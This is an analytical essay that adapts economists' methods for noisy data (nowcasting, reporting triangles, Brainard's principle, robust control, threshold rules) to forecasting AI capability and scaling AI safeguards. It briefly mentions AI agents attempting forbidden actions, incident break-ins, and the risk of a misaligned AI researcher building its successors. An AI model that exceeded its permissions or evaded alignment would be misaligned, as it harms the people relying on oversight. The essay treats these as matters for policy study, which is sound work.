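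Waiting helps if data improve with revision. In *Monetary Policy Rules with Model and Data Uncertainty*, Ghysels, Swanson and Callan (1998) tested rules for reproducing the Fed's interest-rate decisions, using only the data available in each month over more than 20 years. With their best rule, waiting nine months for revised data raised precision by around 50%. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best AI time horizon would grow more than fivefold during that wait.

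### Series that end on different dates

Before an official figure arrives, other series may already contain information about the present. Economists use them to estimate the current value, and call the estimate a nowcast. GDP, for example, is published after the quarter ends, but surveys of firms, employment figures and retail sales appear during it. Each series has its own publication lag, so on any given day some run up to this month and others stop one or two months earlier, a pattern forecasters call a jagged edge.

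Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, showed how to use about 200 such series at once. A regression with 200 explanatory variables would have far too many coefficients to estimate reliably. But economic series tend to rise and fall together, so a dynamic factor model summarises them with a few common movements, called factors. With two factors, the value of series i in month t is

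x(i, t) = m(i) + p(i) × f₁(t) + q(i) × f₂(t) + error

Here m is the series' average, f₁ and f₂ are the factors, and p and q determine how strongly the series follows each of them. "Dynamic" means the model also describes how the factors change from month to month.

The months for which every series is complete are enough to estimate m, p, q and the typical size of each series' own error. A Kalman filter and a related smoothing step then estimate the factors up to the present, giving the least weight to the noisiest series. The model treats a figure that has not arrived as a reading with infinite noise, so its K is zero and it has no effect. The jagged edge therefore needs no special rule. Finally, a regression of past GDP growth on the factors converts their current values into a nowcast.

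A new release changes the nowcast only if it is a surprise. The New York Fed's model, described by Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, predicts each release in advance. The change in the nowcast is the surprise multiplied by a weight that reflects how relevant the series is to GDP. Suppose the model expects employment to rise by 150,000, the published rise is 250,000, and the weight is 0.2 percentage points per 100,000 jobs. The nowcast then rises by 0.2 points. (The New York Fed calls these surprises "news", but they are not the same as revisions that are news in Mankiw and Shapiro's sense.)

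The timing of a release can matter more than its quality. Giannone and colleagues replayed the publication calendar for 1995 to 2004, although they had to use revised data. The group of releases that improved the nowcast most included a survey of businesses around Philadelphia, the first data to describe the current month. Industrial production measures output directly, but it added almost nothing because earlier releases had already supplied most of its information. In the first month of a quarter, the model was less accurate than assuming constant growth, and it became more accurate only after the employment report in the second month. For later quarters, neither the model nor professional forecasters did better than constant growth.

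The Atlanta Fed's nowcast, GDPNow, copies the way government statisticians assemble GDP. It forecasts 13 components from the monthly data that feed into them, uses a factor model to estimate monthly data not yet published, and adds up the results. Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* reports an average absolute error of 0.77 percentage points for the last nowcast before each official release from 2011 to mid-2025. The figures do not show that GDPNow is more accurate than professional forecasters, but it is updated six or seven times a month. A nowcast can change a lot before the official release. For the third quarter of 2021, GDPNow fell from 6.1 percent on 30 July to 1.2 percent by 15 October, and the first official figure was 2.0 percent.

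### When the usual relationships break

Both nowcasts rely on relationships between series that held in the past. The pandemic disrupted these relationships, and accuracy fell sharply.

| Forecast | Measure of error | Before the pandemic | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPNow | Average absolute error | 0.51 | 2.20 |
| Average of professional forecasters | Average absolute error | 0.52 | 1.58 |
| New York Fed model | Root mean square error | 1.1 | 2.8 |

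All errors are in percentage points of annualised growth, measured against the first official estimate. The errors for GDPNow and the professional forecasters cover two periods, 2014 to 2019 and 2020 to mid-2021, and come from TABE's *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021). The New York Fed's errors cover 2006 to 2019 and late 2020 to early 2023, so they leave out the most volatile quarters.

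GDPNow's estimates were especially poor in the first and last quarters of 2020, when infections were rising. The model used neither mobility data nor card payments, so it could not predict that infections would keep people at home, while professional forecasters could follow the news. The forecasters' average also benefits from combining 40 to 60 forecasts, and GDPNow compared better with individual forecasters.

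Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what their new model would have estimated for the second quarter of 2020. In early April it put growth at an annual rate of −2.2 percent. Two weeks later, after very weak business surveys, the estimate was −16.4 percent. Employment figures for April then lowered it to −143.1 percent, which is impossible because an economy cannot lose more than all of its output. The final estimate was −36.4 percent, and the first official figure was −32.9 percent. The model's stated uncertainty did not reflect these swings. After its April update, its 68% probability range for the outcome was only 6.5 percentage points wide.

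This reconstruction also benefits from hindsight, because the new model has a special factor for March to September 2020 that nobody could have specified in advance. The New York Fed suspended its original nowcast in September 2021 and relaunched it two years later (New York Fed, 2023). Even with the new model, extra data stopped making the estimates more accurate. Before the pandemic, the typical error fell from 1.5 points two months before the official release to 1.1 points the day before. Afterwards, it was 2.8 points at both dates.

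A single series can also distort a model's estimate in ordinary times. In early 2025, importers brought gold bars into the United States on an unprecedented scale. Imports in the main customs category rose from about $2 billion in November to nearly $29 billion in January (Higgins, 2025, in *The Switch*). GDPNow lowers its GDP estimate when imports rise, but the official GDP figures handle gold differently, so the surge made the economy look much weaker than it was. On 24 April, the standard model put first-quarter growth at −2.5 percent, while a version adjusted for gold put it at −0.4 percent (investingLive, 2025, *Atlanta GDPNow growth estimate adjusted for exports and imports of gold*).

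Higgins, who created GDPNow, had trouble finding the gold at first because the main trade report listed the bars under "finished metal shapes". An early version of that report gives only a broad category that includes the bars. Higgins dropped the early version's trade figures for that category and kept the rest, which amounts to setting K to zero for one unreliable series. The adjusted model became the standard one on 30 April, according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025).

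A nowcast is harder to repair when many relationships shift together. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020) tried several simple methods on pandemic data. The method that seemed to work best adjusted each nowcast by about the size of the same model's errors during the 2008 financial crisis and the recovery. This method requires a record of an earlier crisis, which AI forecasters do not have.

### A nowcast of AI capability

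AI capability data have a jagged edge too. Developers usually publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model. METR's reading may come weeks later or not at all, and figures on how well the model does real work take longer still. Benchmark scores could therefore help estimate these later measures, as the Philadelphia survey helps estimate GDP.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested this idea by combining many benchmarks into a single capability score, as the Epoch index does, and comparing it with METR's time horizons. The score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The fitted conversion, with C as the capability score, is

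time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's score (C) of around 2.6 converts to a horizon of about 150 minutes, close to METR's original reading of 138. However, small errors in the score change the result considerably, since raising C by 0.1 lengthens the horizon by 45%, or about half a doubling.

An index that explains 85% of the variation in the time horizon can still be imprecise for a single model. Both the index and the horizon rise steeply over time, so even a crude index would track the horizon across several years. Among the seven models METR re-estimated in January, the standard deviation of the horizon is 2.7 doublings. If the index leaves 15% of that variance unexplained, its typical error is still about one doubling. Epoch's prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 missed by roughly that much. In December 2025, Epoch used its index to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours, according to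 Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*. METR had measured 4.8 hours, and revised this to 5.3 hours in January.

If the nowcast has an error of one doubling and the trend forecast has an error of half a doubling, K is 0.2. An index score that implies a horizon one doubling above the trend should raise the estimate by a fifth of a doubling. The score is weak evidence, but it is available on the day of release. Adding more benchmarks would help less than one might expect from their number if they mostly rise and fall together, for the same reason that industrial production added little to the GDP nowcast.

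A nowcast can also cover models too strong for the available tests. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, the AECI, to estimate time horizons of 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.8 and 33.8 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview estimate was 16% lower than the 40.3 hours given in an earlier post, apparently because Anthropic recalculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25.

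METR could not check either value because both exceed 16 hours, but it could compare horizons at 80% success. The earlier post had predicted 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 0.8 doublings lower. The comparison is imperfect because METR had an early version of the model, whereas the index described the version that Anthropic launched. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests.

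*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that Anthropic at first set the scale of its index by giving a score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This error does no harm if the analyst refits the conversion from scores to time horizons on the same vintage of scores it will be applied to, because the regression absorbs the change of scale. Applying an old conversion to new scores would give wrong horizons for every model.

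Timing people on each new task is a slower step. *BRIDGE* (2026) examines whether AI models' results can predict how long a task would take a person, which could make new time horizon tests much quicker to build. But Nguyen and Fithian found almost no change in difficulty across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range AI models' results can hardly distinguish a short task from a long one.

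The link between benchmark scores and horizons could shift, as the link between gold imports and GDP did. Developers might train heavily for one benchmark in the index, which would raise the score without lengthening the horizon. METR's change to longer tasks in November 2026 could also alter the link, because a conversion fitted to the old tasks might not hold for the new ones.

Analysts can watch for such a shift by recording the error of every nowcast. If the nowcasts are repeatedly too high or repeatedly too low, analysts can adjust new ones by the average recent error, much as Foroni and colleagues did. But when a single nowcast is typically wrong by one doubling, the average of four errors has a standard deviation of half a doubling, so a shift of less than a doubling would be hard to detect with four models. This check also needs new METR readings, which can be months apart.

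### Completing an incident count

Incident counts need another method because they are incomplete until late reports arrive. Insurers face the same problem with accidents that have happened but have not yet led to claims, and epidemiologists face it with recent infections that doctors have not yet reported. Both use a reporting triangle, a table with a row for each period in which events occurred and a column for each length of reporting delay. The next table shows one for an invented AI incident registry at the end of the third quarter. Each number is a cumulative count, and we assume that no reports arrive after the third count.

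| Quarter of occurrence | First count | Second count, a quarter later | Third count, two quarters later | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | not yet known | 43 |
| 3 | 30 | not yet known | not yet known | 54 |

The latest counts for the three quarters are 36, 36 and 30, but they aren't directly comparable because reports have had less time to arrive for the more recent quarters. Counts grew by a factor of 1.5 between the first and second columns (from 20 + 24 to 30 + 36) and by a factor of 1.2 between the second and third (from 30 to 36). Applying these growth factors gives 36 × 1.2 ≈ 43 for the second quarter and 30 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 54 for the third. Incidents therefore appear to have risen by half since the first quarter, even though the latest counts show a fall.

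The newest estimate is also the least certain, because each report in the first count represents 1.8 in the total. If incidents occur independently and companies report them independently, chance alone gives the estimate of 54 a standard deviation of about 7. The rise from 43 to 54 is then only 1.5 times its standard deviation. The true uncertainty is larger, because the factor of 1.2 comes from a single quarter and one investigation can uncover several incidents.

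The error that remains after this adjustment is mostly noise, so the K formula applies here too. Suppose the trend projection for the third quarter was 45 incidents, with a standard deviation of 10. K is then 100 / (100 + 49), or about 0.67, and the combined estimate is 45 + 0.67 × 9 = 51.

The growth factors are useful only while reporting delays stay the same. Suppose a law speeds up reporting starting in the fourth quarter, and the true number of incidents stays at 54. Companies now report 80% of them in time for the first count, compared with 56% before, so the first count is 43. Applying the old factors gives 43 × 1.8 = 77, a false rise of more than 40%.

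If the law also prompts companies to clear their backlog, the third quarter's count jumps from 30 to 54 instead of the usual 45. This raises the first growth factor to 120 / 74, or 1.62. With the second factor still at 1.2, the estimates become 65 for the third quarter and 84 for the fourth, although the true total is 54 in both. The method counts faster reporting as more harm, and the new data increase the error.

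New York and Illinois will introduce 72-hour deadlines at the start of 2027, so any registry that covers these states should prepare for this problem. It could start a new triangle for reports filed under the new rules and leave the backlog out of the growth factors. Until the new triangle has a second column, the registry could publish two figures for the latest quarter: the raw count of 43, which would be correct if reporting were already complete, and 77, the estimate from the old factors. If the law has only sped up reporting, the true count should lie between them. The registry could also check incidents that the law doesn't cover, since a real increase in danger would probably raise their number too.

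Recording the date of discovery would narrow the range, because a deadline that starts at discovery shortens only the delay from discovery to report. A registry could keep one triangle for that delay and another for the delay from occurrence to discovery, and change only the first when the law takes effect.

A growth factor cannot account for incidents that nobody ever reports, or for those found by an unforeseen search like the one Anthropic began in July 2026. For months, the count of its break-ins for early 2026 was zero, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. For rare and serious events, a registry would do better to add an expected number of late discoveries, based on how many incidents past searches have found in periods that previously had none on record.

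## How strongly should a decision-maker respond to a noisy indicator?

Even a good estimate of the present doesn't settle how much to do about it. A developer whose newest model seems to be ahead of the trend could add a week of testing or a month, and could restrict access for a few customers or for most of them. Central banks face the same kind of choice, since they can move an interest rate by a quarter of a point or by two points. Economists disagree about whether uncertainty calls for a weaker or a stronger response, but each side's result depends on assumptions that a decision-maker can check. (Measures that are either on or off need a threshold, which is a separate problem.)

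### Responding fully to the best estimate

The basic result is certainty equivalence. Under certain conditions, a policymaker should respond to the best estimate of a quantity exactly as strongly as to a known value. Suppose a risk has size x, a developer sets its safeguards at strength u, and a mismatch costs (x − u)². If x̂ is the best estimate of x, the expected cost is

(x̂ − u)² + variance of x

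The choice of u has no effect on the variance, so the best choice is u = x̂, however uncertain the estimate is.

The best estimate gives a noisy reading only part of the weight. If K, the weight on a new reading, is 0.5, the estimate moves by half the difference between the raw reading and the expected one. A decision-maker who responds fully to the estimate therefore responds to only half of that difference.

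Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy*, proved certainty equivalence for an economy in which prices depend on what people expect the central bank to do. They were partly answering Orphanides, who had argued from 1970s data that a bank should disregard the uncertain output gap and respond only to inflation. In their model, the bank responds to its estimate of the gap as strongly as it would to the true gap, but a noisier measure of potential output has less influence on that estimate. With extreme noise, the best interest rate depends only on the history of prices. The two views therefore lead to much the same policy when data are as bad as they were in the 1970s. The policies differ when the data improve, because a bank that keeps estimating the gap will start to use the better figures.

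Aoki (2003), in *On the optimal monetary policy response to noisy indicators*, also found that a bank with noisy data should respond to its estimates of inflation and the output gap. All these results rest on four assumptions:

- The model is linear. Each extra unit of policy has the same effect as the last, and policy has no upper or lower limit.
- Costs are quadratic. Doing too much is as bad as doing too little by the same amount, and doubling the error quadruples the cost.
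- The policymaker knows how policy works and how noisy the data are. Only the current state of the economy is uncertain.
- The policymaker and the public have the same information.

The fourth assumption matters least for the strength of the response. *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy under Asymmetric Information* (Svensson and Woodford, 2001) assumes that the public knows things the policymaker doesn't. The best response to the estimate still does not depend on the degree of uncertainty, but the central bank can no longer work out the estimate separately from its policy. AI regulators are in this position because developers know more about their models than regulators do. The second and third assumptions are also doubtful for AI, and dropping them can change how strong the response should be.

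A simple rule that uses raw data has no K, so its coefficients must be smaller to compensate for the noise. Orphanides simulated this in a small model of the US economy. When the simulated central bank had data as noisy as the Fed's, the rules that looked best on perfect data performed worse than the Fed's actual record. The best rules for noisy data responded more cautiously to the published figures.

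Noise also matters more for some inputs than for others. In *Monetary Policy in Real-Time Situations*, Glück and Schleicher examined OECD forecasts for seven large economies. GDP growth forecasts made two years ahead explained 0 to 29 percent of the variation in the growth later reported, depending on the country. Inflation forecasts made equally early explained more than half of the variation on average. A rule with fixed weights doesn't adjust for this difference, and Glück and Schleicher concluded that simple rules lead to large policy errors when applied to unadjusted real-time data. They acknowledge that other researchers, including Bernanke and Boivin, found little difference between rules using real-time data and rules using final data.

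### Uncertainty about what a measure does

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, dropped the assumption that the policymaker knows how policy works. Suppose that

outcome = x + b × u

where x is the problem, u is the policy, b is the effect of one unit of policy, and the target is zero. If b is uncertain, the expected squared outcome is

(x + (mean b) × u)² + (variance of b) × u²

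The second term grows with u, because a larger dose of a policy with an uncertain effect makes the outcome less predictable. The best policy balances the two terms:

u = −(mean b) × x / ((mean b)² + variance of b)

If b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, u is −x / 1.25, or 80% of the best response if b were known to be 1.

This caution comes from uncertainty about the effect of policy, not from noise in the data. Barlevy's *Policymaking under uncertainty* adds a random disturbance to the outcome in Brainard's model and shows that the best policy stays the same, because the choice of policy u doesn't change the size of the disturbance. When the reading is noisy and the effect of policy is also uncertain, the two discounts multiply. The table shows the response to a surprising reading as a share of the response with no uncertainty.

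| | Effect of the measure known | Effect uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reading (K = 1) | 100% | 80% |
| Noisy reading (K = 0.5) | 50% | 40% |

Better tests of AI models would raise K but would not shrink the other discount. That discount shrinks only when a developer learns how well its safeguards work, for example by paying people to attack them.

Brainard's result is often used to argue for moving slowly, and *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* finds that gradual adjustment is optimal when the same policymaker acts repeatedly. But the argument depends on a quadratic loss, under which overshooting is as bad as undershooting. That is reasonable for inflation but much less so for safeguards against a serious harm, where doing too much wastes money and doing too little may lead to deaths. Suppose a developer wants to be 84% sure that its safeguards cover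 a risk of size x, and their effect is normally distributed with the same mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5. It then has to plan for an effect of only 0.5 per unit, so uncertainty raises the safeguards it needs from x to 2x, whereas under a quadratic loss the same uncertainty lowered the response to 0.8x.

### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

Even with quadratic costs, uncertainty can justify a stronger response. Söderström showed in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) that a central bank may need to respond more strongly when it doesn't know how persistent inflation is, because a strong response makes future inflation less uncertain. Uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakened the response, as in Brainard. According to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), the result dates back to Craine's work in 1979, and several more complex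 models have since confirmed it.

A much simpler model than Söderström's is enough to see why. Inflation is x points above target, and the bank removes u points of it now at a cost of c × u². The rest carries over to the next period, multiplied by a. The expected cost is

c × u² + A × (x − u)², where A = (mean a)² + variance of a

and the best response is u = x × A / (A + c). With c = 1 and a known to be 1, the bank removes half of the excess. If a still averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 0.5, A rises to 1.25 and the bank removes 56%. In Brainard's formula the variance is attached to the action, whereas here it is attached to the part of the problem that the bank leaves alone.

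If safeguards are too weak for today's models and the developer waits, growth in AI capability will increase the shortfall by a factor nobody knows precisely, which is a reason to deal with more of it now. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandão-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) describes the equivalent advice for central banks as "better safe than sorry", meaning that the bank accepts a modest cost to insure against inflation that stays off target for a long time.

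Both models assume that the policymaker can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Robust control, a method that economists borrowed from engineering, doesn't require any. The policymaker looks at the worst outcome each policy could produce and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Barlevy illustrates the method with a hiker who is one mile from a long straight road but has forgotten which way it is. Walking a mile and then circling the starting point could take up to 7.28 miles, while the robust route never takes more than 6.40.

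Early applications of robust control to monetary policy recommended strong responses, apparently contradicting Brainard. Barlevy argues that this result came from the models used rather than from robust control itself. Robust control also leads to caution in Brainard's own model, and minimising the expected loss leads to strong action in other models. The right response depends on whether acting or holding back exposes the policymaker to more risk. For example, if a safeguard might backfire, perhaps by driving users to a less careful developer, the worst outcome of using it is worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing, so a robust policy may not use it.

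Critics of robust control object that it bases policy on one unlikely scenario. Barlevy replies that calling a scenario unlikely requires the probabilities that the policymaker was assumed to lack. Choosing which scenarios to include is a harder problem in practice. Leaving out the most extreme one can change the recommendation, even though no data distinguish it from the next most extreme. This would be a serious weakness in AI policy, where the disputes are largely about which extreme scenarios to include.

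Errors may also differ in how easily a policymaker can correct them. In 2015, the Fed's interest rate was close to zero. If the Fed raised it too late, it could fight the resulting inflation with further increases, but if it raised it too early and the economy weakened, it had little room to cut. In simulations by Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015), the best policy delayed the first increase by two to three quarters compared with a policy that ignored uncertainty about the economy. The Fed also had to be ready to raise rates quickly once the danger of returning to zero had receded.

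Irreversibility favours early action only where the possible harm is harder to undo than the measure against it. A developer can end an unnecessary release delay next month, but it can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. That favours acting before the evidence is complete. The same reasoning can favour waiting when the measure itself can't be reversed. A company that holds back a model may permanently lose its lead to a competitor, and a regulator may break up a research team that will not re-form.

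### Rules that respond to changes

Orphanides and John Williams proposed a different way to deal with bad estimates of the economy's level, which is to leave the level out. Their rule adjusts the interest rate from wherever it is now, in response to inflation and to the change in economic activity. A version with the output gap is

change in r = 0.5(p − 2) + 0.5 × (y − last quarter's y)

If the error is the same in two consecutive quarters, it cancels out of the last term. Orphanides and van Norden found that errors in the output gap tend to persist. If the errors in consecutive quarters have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the error in the quarterly change is 45% as large as for the error in the level.

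Responding to changes in the output gap rather than its level could have helped in the 1970s, when the Council of Economic Advisers overestimated the growth of potential output by about 1.5 points a year. Over four years, that produces a 6-point error in the gap, which leads to 8 percent inflation under the Taylor rule if the error lasts. Under the rule for changes, the gap appears to fall by 0.375 points each quarter. The interest rate stops changing when inflation is 0.375 points above the 2 percent target, so inflation settles at about 2.4 percent.

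The argument applies only in part to AI capability. An error that lengthens every time horizon by the same proportion cancels out of the proportional change between models and doesn't affect the doubling time. But a change contains the noise of two readings, so if that noise is independent and equally large in each, its standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large in the change as in a single reading. A developer who responds to changes should therefore estimate them from several models rather than just the latest two.

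Estimates of AI's growth rate have also been revised, which is a greater problem for this rule. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the update, two of the group's forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because METR's new set of tasks gave a faster trend than the old one. A planner using 5.5 months expects 2.2 doublings in a year, while one using 4 months expects 3. The second planner therefore expects a time horizon 1.8 times as long as the first does by the end of the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later added that newer data pointed to about 75%.

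A central bank can tolerate an error in the growth rate because the inflation term keeps correcting it. If the interest rate is too low, inflation rises and the rule keeps raising the rate. A developer that tightened its safeguards by a fixed amount for every doubling would have no such correction, so safeguards that started too weak would stay too weak. The developer's rule needs a measure that responds to such errors, as inflation does. One example is the rate at which AI agents attempt forbidden actions in a fixed sample of work. The developer would keep tightening while that rate was above its target. This would work for frequent, minor misbehaviour, but it would not help with a catastrophe that no smaller incidents precede.

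Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025) note in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* that rules that set the change in the interest rate, rather than its level, also do badly when the economic outlook shifts fast, because they are highly inertial. They simulate an inertial rule that gives last quarter's interest rate a weight of 0.85, so the central bank closes only 15% of the distance to the Taylor-type rate each quarter. In their baseline, this rule keeps unemployment steadier than a rule without inertia, but in a recession it performs worse because it cuts rates too slowly.

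Such inertia would be more harmful for AI developers, because capability keeps rising instead of returning to a normal level as the output gap does. If safeguards closed 15% of the distance to their proper level each quarter while that level rose steadily, they would settle 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, quarters behind. They would then always suit the models of 17 months earlier, a lag of almost five doublings if the doubling time is 3.6 months. Developers can avoid this lag by building the expected trend into the forecast, provided the trend is roughly right.

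### A forecast that moved by a year

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply, mainly because of one noisy estimate. METR had reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

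The forecasters focus on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. After the update, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 26 months away to at most 14. The others had expected it later, so their forecasts moved further.

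The group's earlier forecasts had also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model. The group then moved its forecasts to sooner dates. The table gives the median dates for an automated coder, an earlier milestone at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

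| Forecast of | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range was June 2027 to October 2070, so a one- or two-year change in the median was small compared with the stated uncertainty.

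The formula for K roughly shows how much weight METR's figure deserved. Speed-ups multiply, so the calculation uses their logarithms. Suppose the old forecast for November was centred on a speed-up of 1.3, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. Its standard deviation was then about 0.15. Counting only AI's 80% share, METR's range runs from about 1.2 to 2.4. If that is a 95% range, its standard deviation is about 0.17. K is then 0.46, and the estimate rises from 1.3 to about 1.5.

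But a result this unlikely under the old forecast also suggests that the forecast was too confident. If its standard deviation should have been twice as large, K is 0.77 and the estimate rises to 1.6. The theory therefore supports raising the estimated speed-up a lot, though not quite to 1.7. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, which is close to setting K to 1. This gave a median arrival date of February 2027. Runs that also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them use data from the same company.

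Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting, but also thinks many of the changes were overdue because earlier evidence already pointed the same way. The forecasts offer weak evidence that they were overdue. Efficient forecasts shouldn't move in a predictable direction, and these moved earlier three times in a row after December 2025, but three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, provides broader evidence. Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated progress, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A planner who relies on forecasts from the first three groups should consider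 correcting for that bias before applying K, although it comes from a single period of rapid progress and may not last.

### Matching the response to the measure

None of these economists wrote about AI safeguards, so what follows is an inference from their results. The formula u = x × A / (A + c) can rank measures by cost, where x is the estimated shortfall in safeguards, c is the cost of a measure relative to the harm it prevents, and A rises with uncertainty about growth. The costs in the table are invented. Each row gives u / x, the share of the estimated shortfall that a developer should close now if that measure were the only one available.

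| Measure | Cost (c) | Growth known | Growth uncertain | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 0.1 | 91% | 93% | Everything except the time spent |
| Tighter access | 1 | 50% | 56% | Most of it, though some customers may leave |
| Delayed release | 4 | 20% | 24% | It can end the delay, but not recover the lost lead |

The developer should do more testing before taking other measures, and can start without waiting for a refined estimate. Testing requires few resources and, unlike the other measures, improves the data. If extra tests halve the variance of the noise, K rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so the developer can respond more strongly to the results.

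A developer can tighten or loosen access as its best estimate of the risk rises or falls. For example, it might limit a model's riskiest abilities to vetted customers, and admit more of them if later readings are lower. This only works if the developer is as willing to loosen the limits as to tighten them, which Evans and colleagues' policy for the Fed also required. Setting an expiry date for each restriction in advance would help, because someone would then have to justify keeping it. If nobody knows how well the limits work, Brainard's discount applies as long as excessive limits would do as much damage as weak ones. Where weak limits could lead to a disaster, the developer should tighten them further.

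A developer should delay a release in short, renewable periods. After a surprising reading, for example, it could delay for two weeks, run more tests, and then decide whether to extend the delay. A model's weights cannot be taken back once published, so when deciding whether to publish them, the developer should plan for the high end of the uncertainty range, even if the best estimate looks safe.

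Lifland and colleagues call for something far more expensive than any of these, an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowing of AI development. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. This argument depends little on whether the speed-up is 1.5 or 1.7. Mowshowitz gives lower odds for 2027 and still concludes that more time is needed. A government that doubts the forecast but accepts the claim about alignment could begin with steps useful on either timetable, such as more testing and developing the legal and technical means to slow development. Mowshowitz similarly holds that plans should not assume the decisive events will come after 2027, but should still work if they do.

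## Where should a threshold for action be set?

Some decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a developer releases a model or a government opens an inquiry. Someone has to choose the indicator reading at which the decision changes, knowing that the reading will be late and partly wrong. Economists have used such thresholds for bank capital, recessions and currency crises, and their results are a better guide than anything from the AI field so far.

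### The credit gap and bank capital

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators wanted banks to build up extra capital during credit booms, so that they could absorb losses and keep lending when the boom ended. The rule for doing so comes from the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The committee sets international standards for bank regulation, and its indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. This is the debt of households and non-financial firms as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. A Hodrick–Prescott filter estimates the trend from the data up to the current quarter. When the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the suggested extra capital is

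buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

in percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Below 2 points the buffer is zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5 percent. A gap of 6 points gives 1.25 percent.

The committee worked backwards from the time banks need to respond. Banks have up to a year to raise the capital, so the gap had to pass 2 points at least two to three years before a crisis. It also had to stay below 2 points in normal times. In Britain the gap passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004 and reached 10 points two years later, a year before the crisis began. The indicator failed in Germany because the banks' losses came from abroad, and the gap there averaged −11 points in the year before the 2007 crisis.

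The British figures also show that a signal can be good for deciding when to tighten but not when to relax. The gap kept rising during the crisis, to 24 points in early 2009, so a mechanical rule would have held the buffer at its maximum just when banks needed to use it.

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, tested the US credit gap as Orphanides and van Norden had tested the output gap. With the committee's filter, the typical revision was 5.4 points, nearly as large as the typical gap of 6.4. An error that size can change the suggested buffer by 1.7 percentage points, two-thirds of its full range. As with the output gap, most of the error came from estimating the trend at the end of the series, and little from corrections to the data. Waiting a year removed little of the error, since the typical revision over the first year was only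 1.5 points.

Edge and Meisenzahl considered a rule under which regulators act whenever the real-time estimate of the credit-to-GDP gap is in the top tenth of its history. Most of the rule's mistakes were false alarms. It would have caught 91% of the quarters in which the final gap was that high, but only 40% of the quarters it flagged were still that high in the final series. Several methods flagged 2001 to 2003. A 2% capital buffer imposed at the end of 2001, in the trough of a recession, could have cut bank lending by $45 billion to $141 billion.

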